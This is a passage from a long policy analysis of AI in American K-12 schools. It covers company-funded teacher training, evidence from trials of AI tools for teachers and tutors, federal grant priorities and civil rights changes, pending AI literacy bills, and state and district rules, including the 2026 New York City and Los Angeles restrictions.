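The companies have an interest in this training because a teacher who learns to plan lessons in Gemini or Copilot is likely to keep using it, and may introduce it to a hundred students a year. Representative Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, worried at the February hearing that teachers lack the time to sort through different kinds of training and could rely too much on private industry. The union and ISTE+ASCD gain money, as well as influence over how schools adopt AI. Two ISTE+ASCD managers also appear in Education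 Week's coverage as experts calling for more training and guidance, which their organization provides.

A company-funded course can still be useful, because developers know their products well and a free course may be the only one a poor district can offer. But a company has little reason to teach when a student should close the chatbot, the lesson Mote cared about most. A district could check whether a course covers mistakes, privacy and reasons not to use the product, and whether it shows teachers competing tools.

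Public programs are smaller. The Computer Science Teachers Association began a two-year, multistate project in May 2026 to get schools teaching basic computer science and AI skills, with $11 million from the National Science Foundation, Vilcarino reported. The association represents computer science teachers, so it benefits from more classes in the subject, but it doesn't sell a chatbot. Utah has trained more than 6,500 educators to use AI in lesson plans, according to Dusseault and colleagues. Virginia is preparing short courses and training local trainers, who can adapt the material for their own districts. Using local trainers is cheap and spreads the training quickly, though the quality depends on people the state doesn't supervise closely.

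### QuantHub's work in Alabama

Jones offered Alabama as a model for other states. He told the subcommittee that the state ranks third in student enrollment in data science courses, behind California and Virginia, according to the national initiative Data Science 4 Everyone. That is impressive for a state of Alabama's size, but data science is not the same as AI literacy, and the ranking doesn't show how much of the enrollment came from QuantHub's work.

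Jones also said that teachers and administrators had earned "thousands" of hours of professional development. Alabama has more than 40,000 public school teachers, so even 9,000 hours would average less than 15 minutes per teacher. Jones didn't say how many took part; if a few hundred teachers took most of the hours, they may have learned a lot. Students can earn credentials in data and AI literacy that appear in Talent Triad, the state's system for matching workers with employers. The credentials could help students get jobs whether or not the training improved teaching.

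His best-known claim is that QuantHub cut the time needed to make a course module from 200 hours to six, which he called a "twenty-fold" improvement. That was probably a slip, since the drop is about 33-fold and QuantHub's marketing page, *Build Curriculum at the Speed of AI*, says "33x faster". A bigger problem is that the 200 hours cover all the work of making a module, while the six seem to cover only the checking. Any time that staff spend setting up the AI, giving it instructions and testing the result would reduce the gain.

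Jones told the senators that QuantHub had published its process in the *Journal of Applied Instructional Design*. The company's article, *Agentic Workflows for Enhancing Course Development*, by Bartolf, Black and colleagues, describes a chain of AI agents. One interviews the course designer, and others plan the material, write it, check it against set criteria and revise it. The system also looks up information in vetted documents and on the web to reduce the risk of fabricated information.

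The article doesn't include the 200-hour or six-hour figures that Jones gave the Senate. It reports that content review for one course fell from 180 minutes to 45. Work that takes 45 minutes for a whole course can't be the same work that takes six hours for a module, so the article doesn't confirm Jones's claim. It does support the weaker claim that AI can make part of the job much faster. Bartolf and colleagues also report fewer errors, including a drop of more than 50% in design inconsistencies.

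The evidence on learning is limited. Six instructors gave favorable feedback, and students in two courses, of 10 and 41 students, rated their own understanding before and after. In the larger course, the average rating for calculating and plotting moving averages rose from 2.2 to 3.9 out of 5. Most students will feel they know more about a topic after studying it, whoever wrote the lesson. The researchers had no comparison group taught with human-written material and reported no test scores.

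The first pilot of QuantHub's earlier, human-written curriculum shows why Jones emphasized teachers so much. In that pilot, 54% of students completed introductory modules, but fewer than 6% completed the more complex ones. Less than a quarter of the students accounted for about 80% of the activity on the platform. Teachers said that students still learning English and those reading below grade level had particular trouble. The article reports much better engagement with the new material but gives no completion rate for it. A comparison would be difficult anyway, because one of the new courses, BUS 271, appears to be a college course, while the pilot involved middle and high school students.

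### AI literacy as a subject

Teachers need training both to use AI themselves and to teach students about it, as schools increasingly expect them to do. Marten defined AI literacy as understanding how AI systems work, what their limits are, how bias can appear in their output, how to verify information, and why human judgment still matters. A student can be skilled at getting a chatbot to write an essay without understanding any of these things.

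Schools teach about AI in different ways. Mote described a Washington State district that is adding AI units to its Advanced Placement computer science courses, and a high school there that planned a separate course called AI Foundations. An advanced computer science course reaches few students, and probably not those most likely to believe whatever a chatbot tells them. Units in ordinary classes, as Jones proposed, would reach nearly everyone. In Kentucky, a mobile classroom takes AI lessons to students and teachers around the state. In Vermont, the Essex Westford district hired digital learning specialists to run workshops where teachers agree on how to use AI in lessons and assessments, an approach close to what Marten had in mind.

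*Are AI Literacy Lessons Now the Norm?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that many students are already learning about AI at school. How many depends on what counts as a lesson. In the CDT survey, 48% of students said someone at school had given them information about using AI for schoolwork or personal use, but only 19% told RAND that their teachers had trained them to use it for schoolwork. A warning about cheating at the start of term would count as information in the CDT survey but probably not as training in RAND's.

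The witnesses cited frameworks and guides for AI literacy, but no study showing that AI literacy lessons change what students do. Researchers could test this fairly easily by repeating Shaw and Nave's experiment with students, comparing classes that have had the lessons with similar classes that haven't.

### Whether training changes teaching

Research on other kinds of teacher training supports Marten's preference for coaching. *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement* (Kraft, Blazar and Hogan, 2018) combined the results of 60 studies that had causal designs. Coaching improved teaching by 0.49 standard deviations and students' test scores by 0.18. The effects were much smaller in large programs, so coaching teachers across a whole state may help less. Most of the studies concerned reading instruction, and none measured how well coaching works for AI.

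Long training doesn't guarantee results either. *Focusing on Mathematical Knowledge* (Garet et al., 2016) evaluated 93 hours of math training for fourth-grade teachers. The teachers learned more math and improved some parts of their teaching, but their students' scores did not rise. Since 93 hours of training on a familiar subject can fail to help students, two hours on chatbots is unlikely to help them.

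Several trials have tested AI tools that help teachers, which is different from training them. In 2024, England's National Foundation for Educational Research ran one with 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools, published as *ChatGPT in Lesson Preparation*. Teachers in half of the schools planned lessons with ChatGPT and a guide to using it, while teachers in the other half avoided generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent 56 minutes a week on planning, 31% less than the other group's 81 minutes. Experts who judged a sample of the lesson materials without knowing which group had made them saw no clear difference in quality.

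Twenty-five minutes a week is useful, but it wouldn't transform a teacher's job, and the trial didn't measure what students learned. It also couldn't show whether the guide helped, because no group used ChatGPT without it. Meltzer reports that students can become less motivated when they know their teacher used AI.

Feedback on teaching itself looks more promising. *Improving Teachers' Questioning Quality through Automated Feedback* (Demszky et al., 2023) studied 523 math and science teachers in Utah. Software analyzed recordings of their lessons, and some of the teachers received feedback on how often they asked questions that probed students' thinking. Those teachers asked 20% more such questions than the others, though the feedback did not change the other teaching practices the researchers measured. Axios reported that 71% of teachers in the Gallup survey had received no guidance on using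 AI for feedback or coaching on their teaching.

The strongest result for students comes from *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), which reports a trial with about 900 online math tutors and 1,800 students. Half of the tutors could ask an AI for suggestions during a chat, such as a hint or a question for the student, and edit them before sending. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson (66% compared with 62%). For students of the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. Tutors with the AI asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. The AI cost about $20 per tutor a year.

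This trial may be the source of the numbers Mote gave at the hearing without citing a source, which were gains of 4.5 points when a human works with a student without AI and 10 points when the human has AI. If so, she misdescribed them. Both gains in the trial came from adding AI to a human tutor, and the larger one applied only to weaker tutors.

*Tutor CoPilot* also suggests a cheaper way to train people, since the AI shows inexperienced tutors good questions when they need them. But a tutor could send those questions all year without learning to write her own, just as the Turkish students solved practice problems with a chatbot and learned no more from them. To find out, researchers would need to take the AI away and see whether the tutors can write good questions themselves.

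The witnesses' central request has even less direct evidence behind it. None of them cited a trial of AI training for teachers that measured its effects on students. A district introducing a new AI tutor could run one at little extra cost. It would give every school the tutor, randomly choose which schools get coaching for teachers in the first year, and compare their students' results with those at the other schools on a test taken without AI. The other schools would get the coaching a year later if it proved worthwhile.

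## What the federal government can do and has done

A federal agency could pay for a trial of AI training for teachers, and most of Mote's other requests also depended on the federal government. But states and districts make most of the decisions about American schools, and the federal government supplies roughly a tenth of the schools' money. It influences schools mainly through conditions on grants, privacy and civil rights law, research, and guidance.

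### The limits of federal power

Grant conditions work because schools want the money. For example, a district that takes E-Rate discounts for internet access must filter obscene material. FERPA and the main civil rights laws work similarly because they apply to schools that receive federal funds, as nearly all public schools do. Agencies can also use guidance to explain how they read a law or to recommend good practice, but guidance is weaker because it creates no new legal duties and the next administration can withdraw it.

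Federal law also protects local control of what schools teach. Under the General Education Provisions Act, officials can't use a federal education program to control a school's curriculum, instruction, staffing or choice of textbooks. The Every Student Succeeds Act bars them from using grants to make states adopt particular academic standards.

The Education Department therefore couldn't order every eighth-grader to take a course on AI. Congress could require districts that buy AI tools with a federal grant to have vendors delete student data on a set date, because the rule would govern data, not teaching. A federal list of approved AI tutors would be harder to defend, since a tutor is a commercial product but also serves some of the same purposes as a textbook. Congress could avoid much of this problem by regulating the companies directly, as it did with COPPA.

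### Grants and guidance that promote AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14277, "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth," on April 23, 2025. The order created a White House task force and gave the Education Department 90 days to explain how schools could use federal grants for AI. The administration also launched a Presidential AI Challenge. Legis1 reported that more than 5,000 students and 1,000 educators had registered by late 2025.

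In July 2025, the U.S. Department of Education issued guidance on AI and confirmed that schools could spend existing grants on it if they followed each program's rules, so a district could buy an AI tutor without waiting for a new grant program. One of the guidance's principles for responsible use was that parents should understand how AI systems work and have a meaningful part in decisions about adopting them.

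The department then made AI a priority for its discretionary grants, which applicants compete for. The U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026) appeared on April 13, 2026, and took effect a month later. The department can attach the priority to a competition in three ways:

- With an absolute priority, it considers only applications that meet the priority.
- With a competitive preference, it gives those applications extra points or chooses them over others of similar merit. If the bonus were five points, an AI project that scored 88 would beat another project that scored 91.
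- With an invitational priority, it expresses interest in AI projects but gives them no advantage.

The priority lists 22 kinds of project, and an applicant needs to propose only one. A project could teach students to spot AI-generated misinformation, use AI in services for children with disabilities, or cut paperwork. Bailey (2026), the American Enterprise Institute fellow who gave the Senate a statement in 2025, explains in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority* that the education secretary can attach the priority to existing competitions. Bailey stresses that it is not a regulation, a mandate or a new program. Its effect therefore depends on which competitions use it and how many points it carries.

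More than 300 parties commented on the draft. In response, the department added the words "age-appropriate" and "ethical," and a new category for training teachers to consider children's development and safety when choosing AI tools. That category is the closest thing to a guardrail in the priority, but applicants can choose a different one.

The department rejected most of the binding rules that commenters wanted, which included national standards for AI literacy, a right for parents to opt out, and mandatory bias testing. It declined to set federal requirements, replying that safety "is optimally decided at the state and local level." It also left open whether it would ask applicants in each competition for evidence that a tool works. Where it doesn't ask, an applicant could win money for a tool that doesn't meet even Mote's Tier 4 requirement.

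In an August 20, 2026 letter, Assistant Secretary Kirsten Baesler gave schools guidance on the educational value of technology and on screen time, according to THE Journal's *Department of Education Issues New Guidance on Education Technology and Screen Time* (2026). Mote had raised the same subject two months earlier when she discussed her idea of "screen value," but there is no evidence that the hearing prompted the letter.

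### The technology office and the transfers of June 16

While promoting AI, the administration cut the staff who advised schools on it. It closed the Office of Educational Technology in 2025 as part of layoffs across the department, K-12 Dive reported. The senators who wrote to GAO still cited the office's 2023 report on AI to support the view that AI tools work best when they add to human teaching.

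On the morning of the hearing, the U.S. Department of Education announced that it would hand more of its work to other agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services would take over special education, and the Department of Justice would enforce civil rights and student privacy law in schools. The Education Department had already signed ten agreements over the previous year, and it said the four new ones would reduce bureaucracy and draw on the other agencies' expertise. Lieberman (2026) reported in *Education Department Moves Special Ed. and Civil Rights to Other Agencies* that officials had been previewing changes to special education and civil rights enforcement for months, so the timing doesn't suggest a response to the hearing.

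The department made the transfers through interagency agreements, in which one federal agency contracts with another for services. Agencies had not previously used them to move entire programs, according to Education Week (2026). The administration acted without congressional approval, Legis1 reported.

The new arrangement could complicate complaints about AI. If a program that drafts special education plans gave girls weaker goals than boys and also leaked their disability records, HHS would handle the special education issue, and Justice would handle the discrimination and privacy issues. Justice has more experience with litigation, which may help in a serious case, but a parent or principal would have to deal with two agencies, neither of which focuses mainly on schools.

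### Less protection against biased tools

Civil rights law offers a way to challenge an AI tool that treats some groups of students worse than others, but the administration narrowed that option considerably in 2026.

In Liang's 2023 tests, seven AI detectors wrongly flagged many more essays by students who learned English as a second language than by other students. A school that punished every student flagged by such a detector could punish students of certain national origins much more often. Until July 2026, the Education Department could investigate this effect, which lawyers call "disparate impact," as possible discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, even if nobody at the school intended it.

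The Education Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on July 23. It will now treat a policy with unequal effects as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Intent is very hard to show when a school has simply bought an AI detector and trusted its scores. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so families had depended on the government to enforce the rule.

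In its announcement, the U.S. Department of Education argued that the old rule let demographic data alone prove a violation, which pushed schools to consider race in decisions such as student discipline, its main example. It also said the change brought the regulations into line with the law. McClellan (2026), in *McClellan Letter to the Office of Civil Rights on Rescission*, objected that the department had dropped a longstanding enforcement tool without first asking for public comment. Neither the announcement nor the change specifically targeted AI, but AI tools are especially likely to cause this kind of harm because a developer can build a biased system without meaning to.

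Title VI covers race, color and national origin. A complaint that a detector is unfair to autistic students would fall under disability law, which the July change did not amend.

On December 3, 2026, the U.S. Department of Education also withdrew 118 guidance documents that it called "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). They included Biden-era guidance on AI bias (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*), probably *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the department's civil rights office issued in November 2024. Schools must still obey the civil rights laws, but they no longer have the department's explanation of how those laws apply to AI.

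### The order against state AI laws

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state laws regulating AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one directed the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge such laws in court, and White House advisers to draft a bill that would override them. EducationCounsel's *DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Regulations, EO on State AI Laws* (2025) alerted education clients to the order.

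The order's exceptions for child safety, which K-12 Dive reported, apply to the proposed bill but not to the lawsuits. The bill is also supposed to leave alone states' rules on their own purchase and use of AI. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, said the administration would push back only on "the most onerous examples of state regulation" and would not oppose "kid safety" measures, Legis1 reported.

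A law that stops companion chatbots from flirting with 13-year-olds is clearly about child safety. It is less clear whether a law requiring vendors to test essay graders for racial bias would count. The exception for states' own use of AI might protect a testing law that covered only software bought by public schools, but probably not one that covered every company selling an essay grader in the state.

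### Arguments for and against this approach

The administration's best argument is that families and local educators know their students better than federal officials do. It made this argument when it declined to set national standards for age-appropriate AI lessons, which it might not have had the legal authority to impose. It also argued that students need to learn to use AI to compete for jobs and to keep the United States ahead in the technology. Representative Tim Walberg, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House education committee, warned in January 2026 against rushing into "sweeping new rules and regulations." The trials partly support that caution, because their results conflict on which kinds of AI tutor help students, and a federal rule written now could favor the wrong design.

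Many critics who commented on the draft priority wanted children to learn basic skills before using AI, or objected to schools using tools that nobody had properly tested. The department answered that it was not itself giving AI to students, which was true, but it was preparing to reward applicants who did. Smith (2026), in *Are kids “guinea pigs for chatbots”?*, reported that Education Secretary Linda McMahon was still arguing for classroom AI in August, while evidence that it works remained limited.

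Opposition comes from some conservatives as well as Democrats. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urges policymakers to scrutinize proposals that rely on for-profit education platforms. It warns that safeguards "often arrive too late" when powerful technologies come without clear limits.

Representative Bobby Scott of Virginia, the senior Democrat on Walberg's committee, focused on the government's loss of expertise. He said that closing the technology office, cutting funding at the Institute of Education Sciences and trying to shrink the civil rights office had made it harder to study and regulate AI in schools. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the same hearing that vendors often don't disclose whether they have tested a tool for bias or based it on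 research about learning. Districts have trouble making good local decisions without that information.

Local control makes more sense for some decisions than for others. Communities can reasonably disagree about whether seven-year-olds should use a chatbot, but whether a particular chatbot gives dangerous advice or sends student data to another company doesn't depend on the community. The United States has about 13,000 school districts, and having each of them investigate the same product would be wasteful. Marten similarly told the senators that states and districts shouldn't all have to develop their own evidence.

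Adeel Khan, the chief executive of the vendor MagicSchool AI, told the House that shared standards and guardrails were necessary. He thought the most useful federal role was to protect children and to pay for training, evidence and purchasing guidance. His company would gain from federal money for schools to adopt AI, but shared standards could expose weaknesses in its products.

### Mote's office, lab and research program

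Mote asked Congress to restore the Office of Educational Technology with a full staff. If it couldn't go back into the Education Department, she would accept a similar office at HHS or the Department of Labor. The office would evaluate classroom tools, publish plain-language safety guides for families, and run a "National Child-AI Safety in Schools Lab."

The lab could do nationally what Delaware's is meant to do for one state. A state team might manage 50 test conversations about self-harm with each tutor, while a national lab could run thousands and repeat them after every major update. Mote argued that this would protect schools and help small companies, since a startup could point to one national result instead of answering a different questionnaire from every district. She did not estimate the lab's cost or say whether it could keep a failing product out of schools.

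She said that shared measures should ensure that public money goes "exclusively" to technologies verified as safe, accessible and effective for teaching. If Congress took this literally, it would be one of the strictest guardrails in her testimony and would conflict with her proposal to admit tools at Tier 4, where a vendor needs only a good reason to expect a benefit. A sensible version would require proof that a tool is safe before a school can spend federal money on it, and allow more time to prove that it helps students learn.

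She also said the American branch of the Global EdTech Trialing Network, which her organization supports, had called for federal "testbeds," where schools would try tools in real classrooms under supervision. These trials would complement the lab, since test conversations can't show whether students learn.

Her third request was for three federal agencies to run a joint research program. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research on computing and learning, the Institute of Education Sciences (IES) is the Education Department's research arm, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds research on children's health and brain development. Mote wanted the program to cover four subjects:

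- how flattering chatbots and instant feedback affect memory
- what years of using companion chatbots do to adolescents
- how to define and measure screen value
- how "stealth assessments," in which software grades students as they work without giving them a separate test, affect their performance and well-being over time

The second subject shows why a joint program might help. To learn whether three years with a companion chatbot changes a teenager's friendships, researchers would need to understand both adolescent development and how the software works, and they would need schools willing to take part for years. The chatbot might also change completely during the study, so research on a lasting feature, such as whether a chatbot remembers past conversations, would stay useful longer than research on one product.

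Mote also wanted research on preventing sexual deepfakes and on checking ages without collecting identity documents or face scans. One method she mentioned, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a teenager's phone confirm that its owner is over 16 without revealing a name or birthday.

The main shortage is of good studies. Stanford's collection grew from 818 papers to 1,686 between its two reviews, Walker and colleagues report, but only 52 of those, about 3%, are strong causal studies. Federal money could help by paying for large trials and long follow-ups, which few university researchers can afford, but the cuts at IES have made that harder. *We Need Research on AI in Schools* (Langreo, 2026) covered a separate report that October, which also called for federal funding. By early December, there was no sign that Congress had created the lab or the joint program.

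### What the senators asked GAO to study

Tuberville, Blunt Rochester and Kaine asked GAO for the study twelve days before the hearing, so the testimony did not prompt it. Their letter, posted by the Office of Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026), has three sets of questions.

The first concerns critical thinking and achievement. The senators asked what researchers and educators have observed, how students use AI in class and for homework, how often they use it for homework, and who supervises them. They also asked when AI helps students learn to think critically and when it hinders them. Finally, they asked whether general chatbots and education-specific tools affect learning differently, which is directly relevant to Mote's waterfall.

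The second set of questions concerns how teachers use AI, who trains them, whether their tools need approval, and whether colleges that prepare new teachers cover AI. The senators also asked how much states and districts spend on AI tools and training, and how far their guidance relies on evidence of results. To show teachers' unease, they cited a Pew Research Center survey, published in May 2024, in which a quarter of teachers thought AI tools did more harm than good in schools. Opinion may have changed since then.

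The third set covers special education. The senators asked how students use AI as assistive technology under their IEPs, and what benefits and problems educators have seen. They also asked whether teachers who draft IEPs with AI have learned about the legal, privacy and safety risks.

GAO could be especially useful on training and spending. Existing surveys of training count different things, and GAO can gather records and interview officials in several states. It is less likely to settle the questions about critical thinking, because it usually reviews existing research instead of running classroom trials and would face the same gaps as the Stanford team. The letter has no question about companion chatbots, and it raises privacy only in connection with special education.

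According to a Legis1 report from around the time of the hearing, GAO replied that it planned to start very soon. By early December 2026, GAO had not published a report, and there was no public update on its progress. GAO studies often take a year or more, so this isn't surprising after six months.

### Four bills on AI education

Four bills in Congress deal directly with teaching students about AI. All four seem mainly about AI literacy, and the available descriptions mention no safety requirements for AI products.

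| Bill | What it would do | Guardrails on AI tools | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Support states in writing academic standards for AI | None described | Introduced September 2025 |
| LIFT AI Act | Fund AI literacy materials and teacher training through NSF | None described | Introduced |
| H.R. 8747 | Give states and districts authority over AI literacy curricula and fund teacher training | None described | Introduced 2026 |
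| S. 4414 | Improve AI literacy education in elementary and secondary schools | None described | Introduced May 4, 2026 |

The RAISE Act has the closest connection to the subcommittee. Blunt Rochester introduced it with Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Cassidy, the chairman of the full HELP Committee, was an original cosponsor. Federal law already requires states to have standards in math, reading and science, and lets them add other subjects. The bill would encourage them to add AI, according to *Senators Blunt Rochester, Husted Introduce Bill to Integrate AI in Classrooms* (Office of Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester, 2025). A state could use its standards to teach students to check a chatbot's answers, but the bill wouldn't make the chatbot safer. New York's unrelated RAISE Act regulates companies that develop the most powerful AI models.

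Representative Randy Fine, a Florida Republican, sponsored H.R. 8747, the K–12 AI Literacy and Readiness Act. Its promise of local control over curricula would change little, because states and districts already have that control. Its money for teacher training would matter more. Legis1 describes only the general purpose of S. 4414, so it is hard to say how that bill would differ from the others in practice.

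AI literacy could still act as a guardrail if it makes students more likely to question a chatbot's answers. Most of the bills that would directly restrict AI products are about companion chatbots and children's online safety.

None of the four education bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

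## State rules and district bans

States and school districts have acted ahead of Congress. In September 2026 the two largest districts went further than any Senate witness had recommended. New York City barred students through eighth grade from using generative AI, and Los Angeles barred all students from using it on school devices.

### Which rules bind a school

State legislators can write binding classroom rules into law, order districts to write their own, or just tell the state's education agency to give advice. Illinois took the last course. WAND, an Illinois television station, reported that a new law gave the State Board of Education until July 1, 2026, to publish guidance on AI. Districts don't have to follow that guidance.

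Guidance that a state agency issues on its own initiative is just as optional. It also tends to be too broad for a teacher to apply directly, according to Education Week, so district leaders have to translate it for their staff.

A district's policy binds teachers and students, because the district employs the teachers and can discipline the students. Within that policy, a teacher can set rules for her own class or for one assignment. She can forbid a chatbot that the district permits, but she can't override a district ban.

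Many districts let teachers decide whether students may use AI. Britten (2026), in *Study*, classified the published policies of 122 districts and schools in 38 states. The largest group, 44.3%, let students use AI only when a teacher authorized it. Under such a policy, a student could use a chatbot with permission in history and be accused of cheating for doing the same thing in English.

Britten's results also show that state guidance can have little influence on local policy. Of the districts and schools in the sample, 63% were in states with official guidance, but only 15.6% referred to state guidance in their own policies. Districts and schools adopted policies more reliably when state law required them to.

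### What the trackers count

*Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* (Bushweller, 2025), an Education Week tally updated on November 16, 2026, lists at least 11 states with a comprehensive policy on AI in schools. By June 10, states had enacted 11 of the 71 bills that FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) was following in 27 states. At least two of the 11 enacted bills are from Utah, and Ohio's law isn't among them because it passed in 2025.

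Other counts differ. *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026), from the education advocacy group ExcelinEd, found eight states with enacted laws in May, and Pluribus News put the year's new laws at more than a dozen. Kiowa County Press' *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* cites a MultiState count of more than 134 bills in 31 states, nearly twice FutureEd's total. MultiState included bills on data privacy and training, while FutureEd counted only those on classroom instruction.

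Guidance is much more common than law. At least 37 states had guidance by September, according to ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026). Playlab, which supplies AI tools to schools, counted 40 states and Puerto Rico that month.

In early 2026, 79% of districts had guidelines on generative AI, up from 57% a year before, according to CoSN's survey of technology leaders. Only 38% had written a new policy specifically for AI, while 56% had added AI to their existing rules on acceptable use of technology. Just 1% described their approach as a ban.

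Britten found a higher figure, with 7.4% of the sample prohibiting AI. That category includes handbooks that treat any AI use as plagiarism and don't let students ask permission. A technology director might not call such a rule a ban, though a student penalized under it probably would. The sample also includes individual schools, and Britten doesn't present it as nationally representative.

Teachers seem less aware of any rules. Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) describes a survey in which fewer than 40% of teachers said their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI and academic integrity. This is well below CoSN's 79% but closer to its figures for academic integrity specifically, where 32% of districts had updated their rules for AI in 2025 and 46% had by 2026. A district can therefore have AI guidelines without having explained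 when using AI counts as cheating.

### Laws in Ohio, Oklahoma and Utah

Ohio's rule is the simplest. Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) requires every school district to adopt an AI policy by July 1, 2026, and lets districts use the state's model. It sets no penalty for missing the deadline and no minimum content for a district's own policy, so a district can comply whether it bans chatbots or provides them. Under the law, parents and teachers can at least expect an answer when they ask what their district's policy is.

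Oklahoma specifies much more of what district rules must contain. Under the Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026), each school board must adopt a policy before the 2027–28 school year. AI can't be the "primary basis" for grades, discipline, placement or other high-stakes decisions. Districts must tell parents every year which AI tools they use, who supplies them, what kinds of student data the tools collect and how far the district shares that data. Parents can withdraw a child from student-facing AI at any time, and the school can't penalize the child academically or withhold core lessons as a result.

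The annual list could be hard to compile in a district with thousands of digital tools, and the law's rule on human review is even harder to follow. An educator or authorized employee must review AI output before anyone uses it in instruction, feedback, assessment or decisions. That is practical for a lesson plan, but read literally, the rule would also require someone to approve each reply from an AI tutor before the student sees it. Tutors in the British trial approved replies this way, but a teacher could not do so with thirty students typing at once. The state education department could clarify the rule in its guidance. Until it does, cautious districts may avoid AI tutors.

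The Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) requires the State Board of Education to write a model policy that bars students from using generative AI to complete academic work unless an educator authorizes it for a specific instructional purpose. Schools must notify parents in writing when they use generative AI in class. Teachers can't let it grade work independently, though the rule allows them to review grades AI suggests.

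Each Utah district must base its own policy on the model, hold a public meeting about its wider technology policy, and review its AI policy at least every two years. If a district doesn't adopt a policy, the state's model applies automatically. The board can also delay or withhold some technology funding from districts that don't comply. This makes the law much harder to ignore than Ohio's. High schools may still offer supervised AI courses with parents' written consent, and the limits on classroom technology don't override a student's disability plan.

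Some legislators wanted firmer age limits. A Florida proposal would have kept most AI teaching tools from students below sixth grade. It passed the state Senate 37–1 but died in the House, Kiowa County Press reported. In New York, Assemblymember Robert Carroll introduced a bill to ban most classroom AI through eighth grade, with exceptions for diagnostic tests and students with disabilities.

The people who run school technology mostly want advice from states rather than mandates. In CoSN's survey, 55% to 69% preferred non-binding guidance, depending on the subject, and no more than 18% wanted formal requirements on any subject. One reason is that states often impose duties without paying for them. ExcelinEd notes that most proposals also leave districts to vet products while asking vendors to disclose little about how they tested them.

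### The first ChatGPT bans

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland did the same, according to *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Officials mainly worried that students would use ChatGPT to cheat.

By May 2023, David Banks, New York's chancellor at the time, was ready to "embrace" the technology's potential. By August, Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy. The reversals reflected a more hopeful view of AI rather than research on the bans, since a few months was too little time to find out whether blocking ChatGPT had helped students learn.

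Banning generative AI is technically harder for a district now than in 2023, when it could block one website. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, points out that design programs such as Canva now include generative AI, as do some translation and read-aloud tools, and that Google puts AI summaries above its search results. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that it may be impossible to switch the technology off for a whole school.

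### The restrictions of September 2026

New York City and Los Angeles both announced their new restrictions on September 2, 2026. New York published its policy in some detail in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) and New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. Most of what is known about the Los Angeles policy comes from LAist, a local news outlet, and from a spokesperson's answers to K-12 Dive.

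| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who can't use generative AI | Students through grade 8, nearly 600,000 | All students, about 378,000 |
| High school students | AI literacy lessons, career courses and limited pilots | Same restriction as younger students |
| Exceptions | Assistive technology and other tools needed by students with disabilities or English learners | None in K-12 Dive's report |
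| Teachers | May use approved tools for planning and operations, not grading | No new limits in K-12 Dive's report |
| Duration | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| Next step | Advisory report in April 2027 | Committee recommendations by the end of the school year |

### New York City's moratorium

New York's policy was much looser at first. In March, New York City Public Schools (2026) released guidance that sorted AI uses by traffic-light colors. Mills Rodrigo reported that nearly all student use was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. More than 100 people came to a seven-hour meeting that spring to demand a moratorium, according to Legis1. Chancellor Kamar Samuels later admitted that the draft "missed the mark", and the district paused software purchases over the summer.

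The moratorium covers all software with student-facing generative AI, from the city's classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. The city also ended individual screen use through second grade and recommended daily limits of 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8.

All high school students must complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases, privacy and appropriate use. Students in career programs can use the AI tools their courses require, under supervision. Otherwise, a high school can apply to join one or more of five pilots, which are limited to five classes per school and 50,000 students in total. The moratorium covers about two-thirds of the city's students, which leaves roughly 300,000 in high school, so the pilots can reach at most one in six of them.

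The pilots allow only brief use. Students spend about 15 minutes a week on Quill, a reading and writing tool, and 20 minutes on Edia, a math coach. They may use Edia in class but never for homework. A student can take part in only one pilot.

Teachers can still plan lessons with AI if the city has approved the tool. They can't use it for grading, monitoring behavior, or decisions about placement, promotion or graduation. Qualified professionals must develop all special education documents, and only qualified staff may provide counseling. The grading rule is stricter than Oklahoma's, which lets AI contribute to a grade if it isn't the main basis.

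Enforcement is the least developed part of New York City's AI ban. Officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs schools already used but didn't name them, according to Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC’s new AI ban and screen time limits* (2026). They also admitted they had little hard data on how much AI was in use, so a teacher might not know that a familiar program now broke the rules. Michael Mulgrew, who heads the city's teachers' union, wanted the city to demand safeguards from vendors first, "rather than expect school communities or individual educators to figure out after the fact" which products were allowed.

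The city's existing approval process checks only privacy and security, but officials have promised to also examine bias and teaching value. In late November the moratorium was still in place, and the city was still developing a plan to evaluate the pilots.

### The Los Angeles restriction

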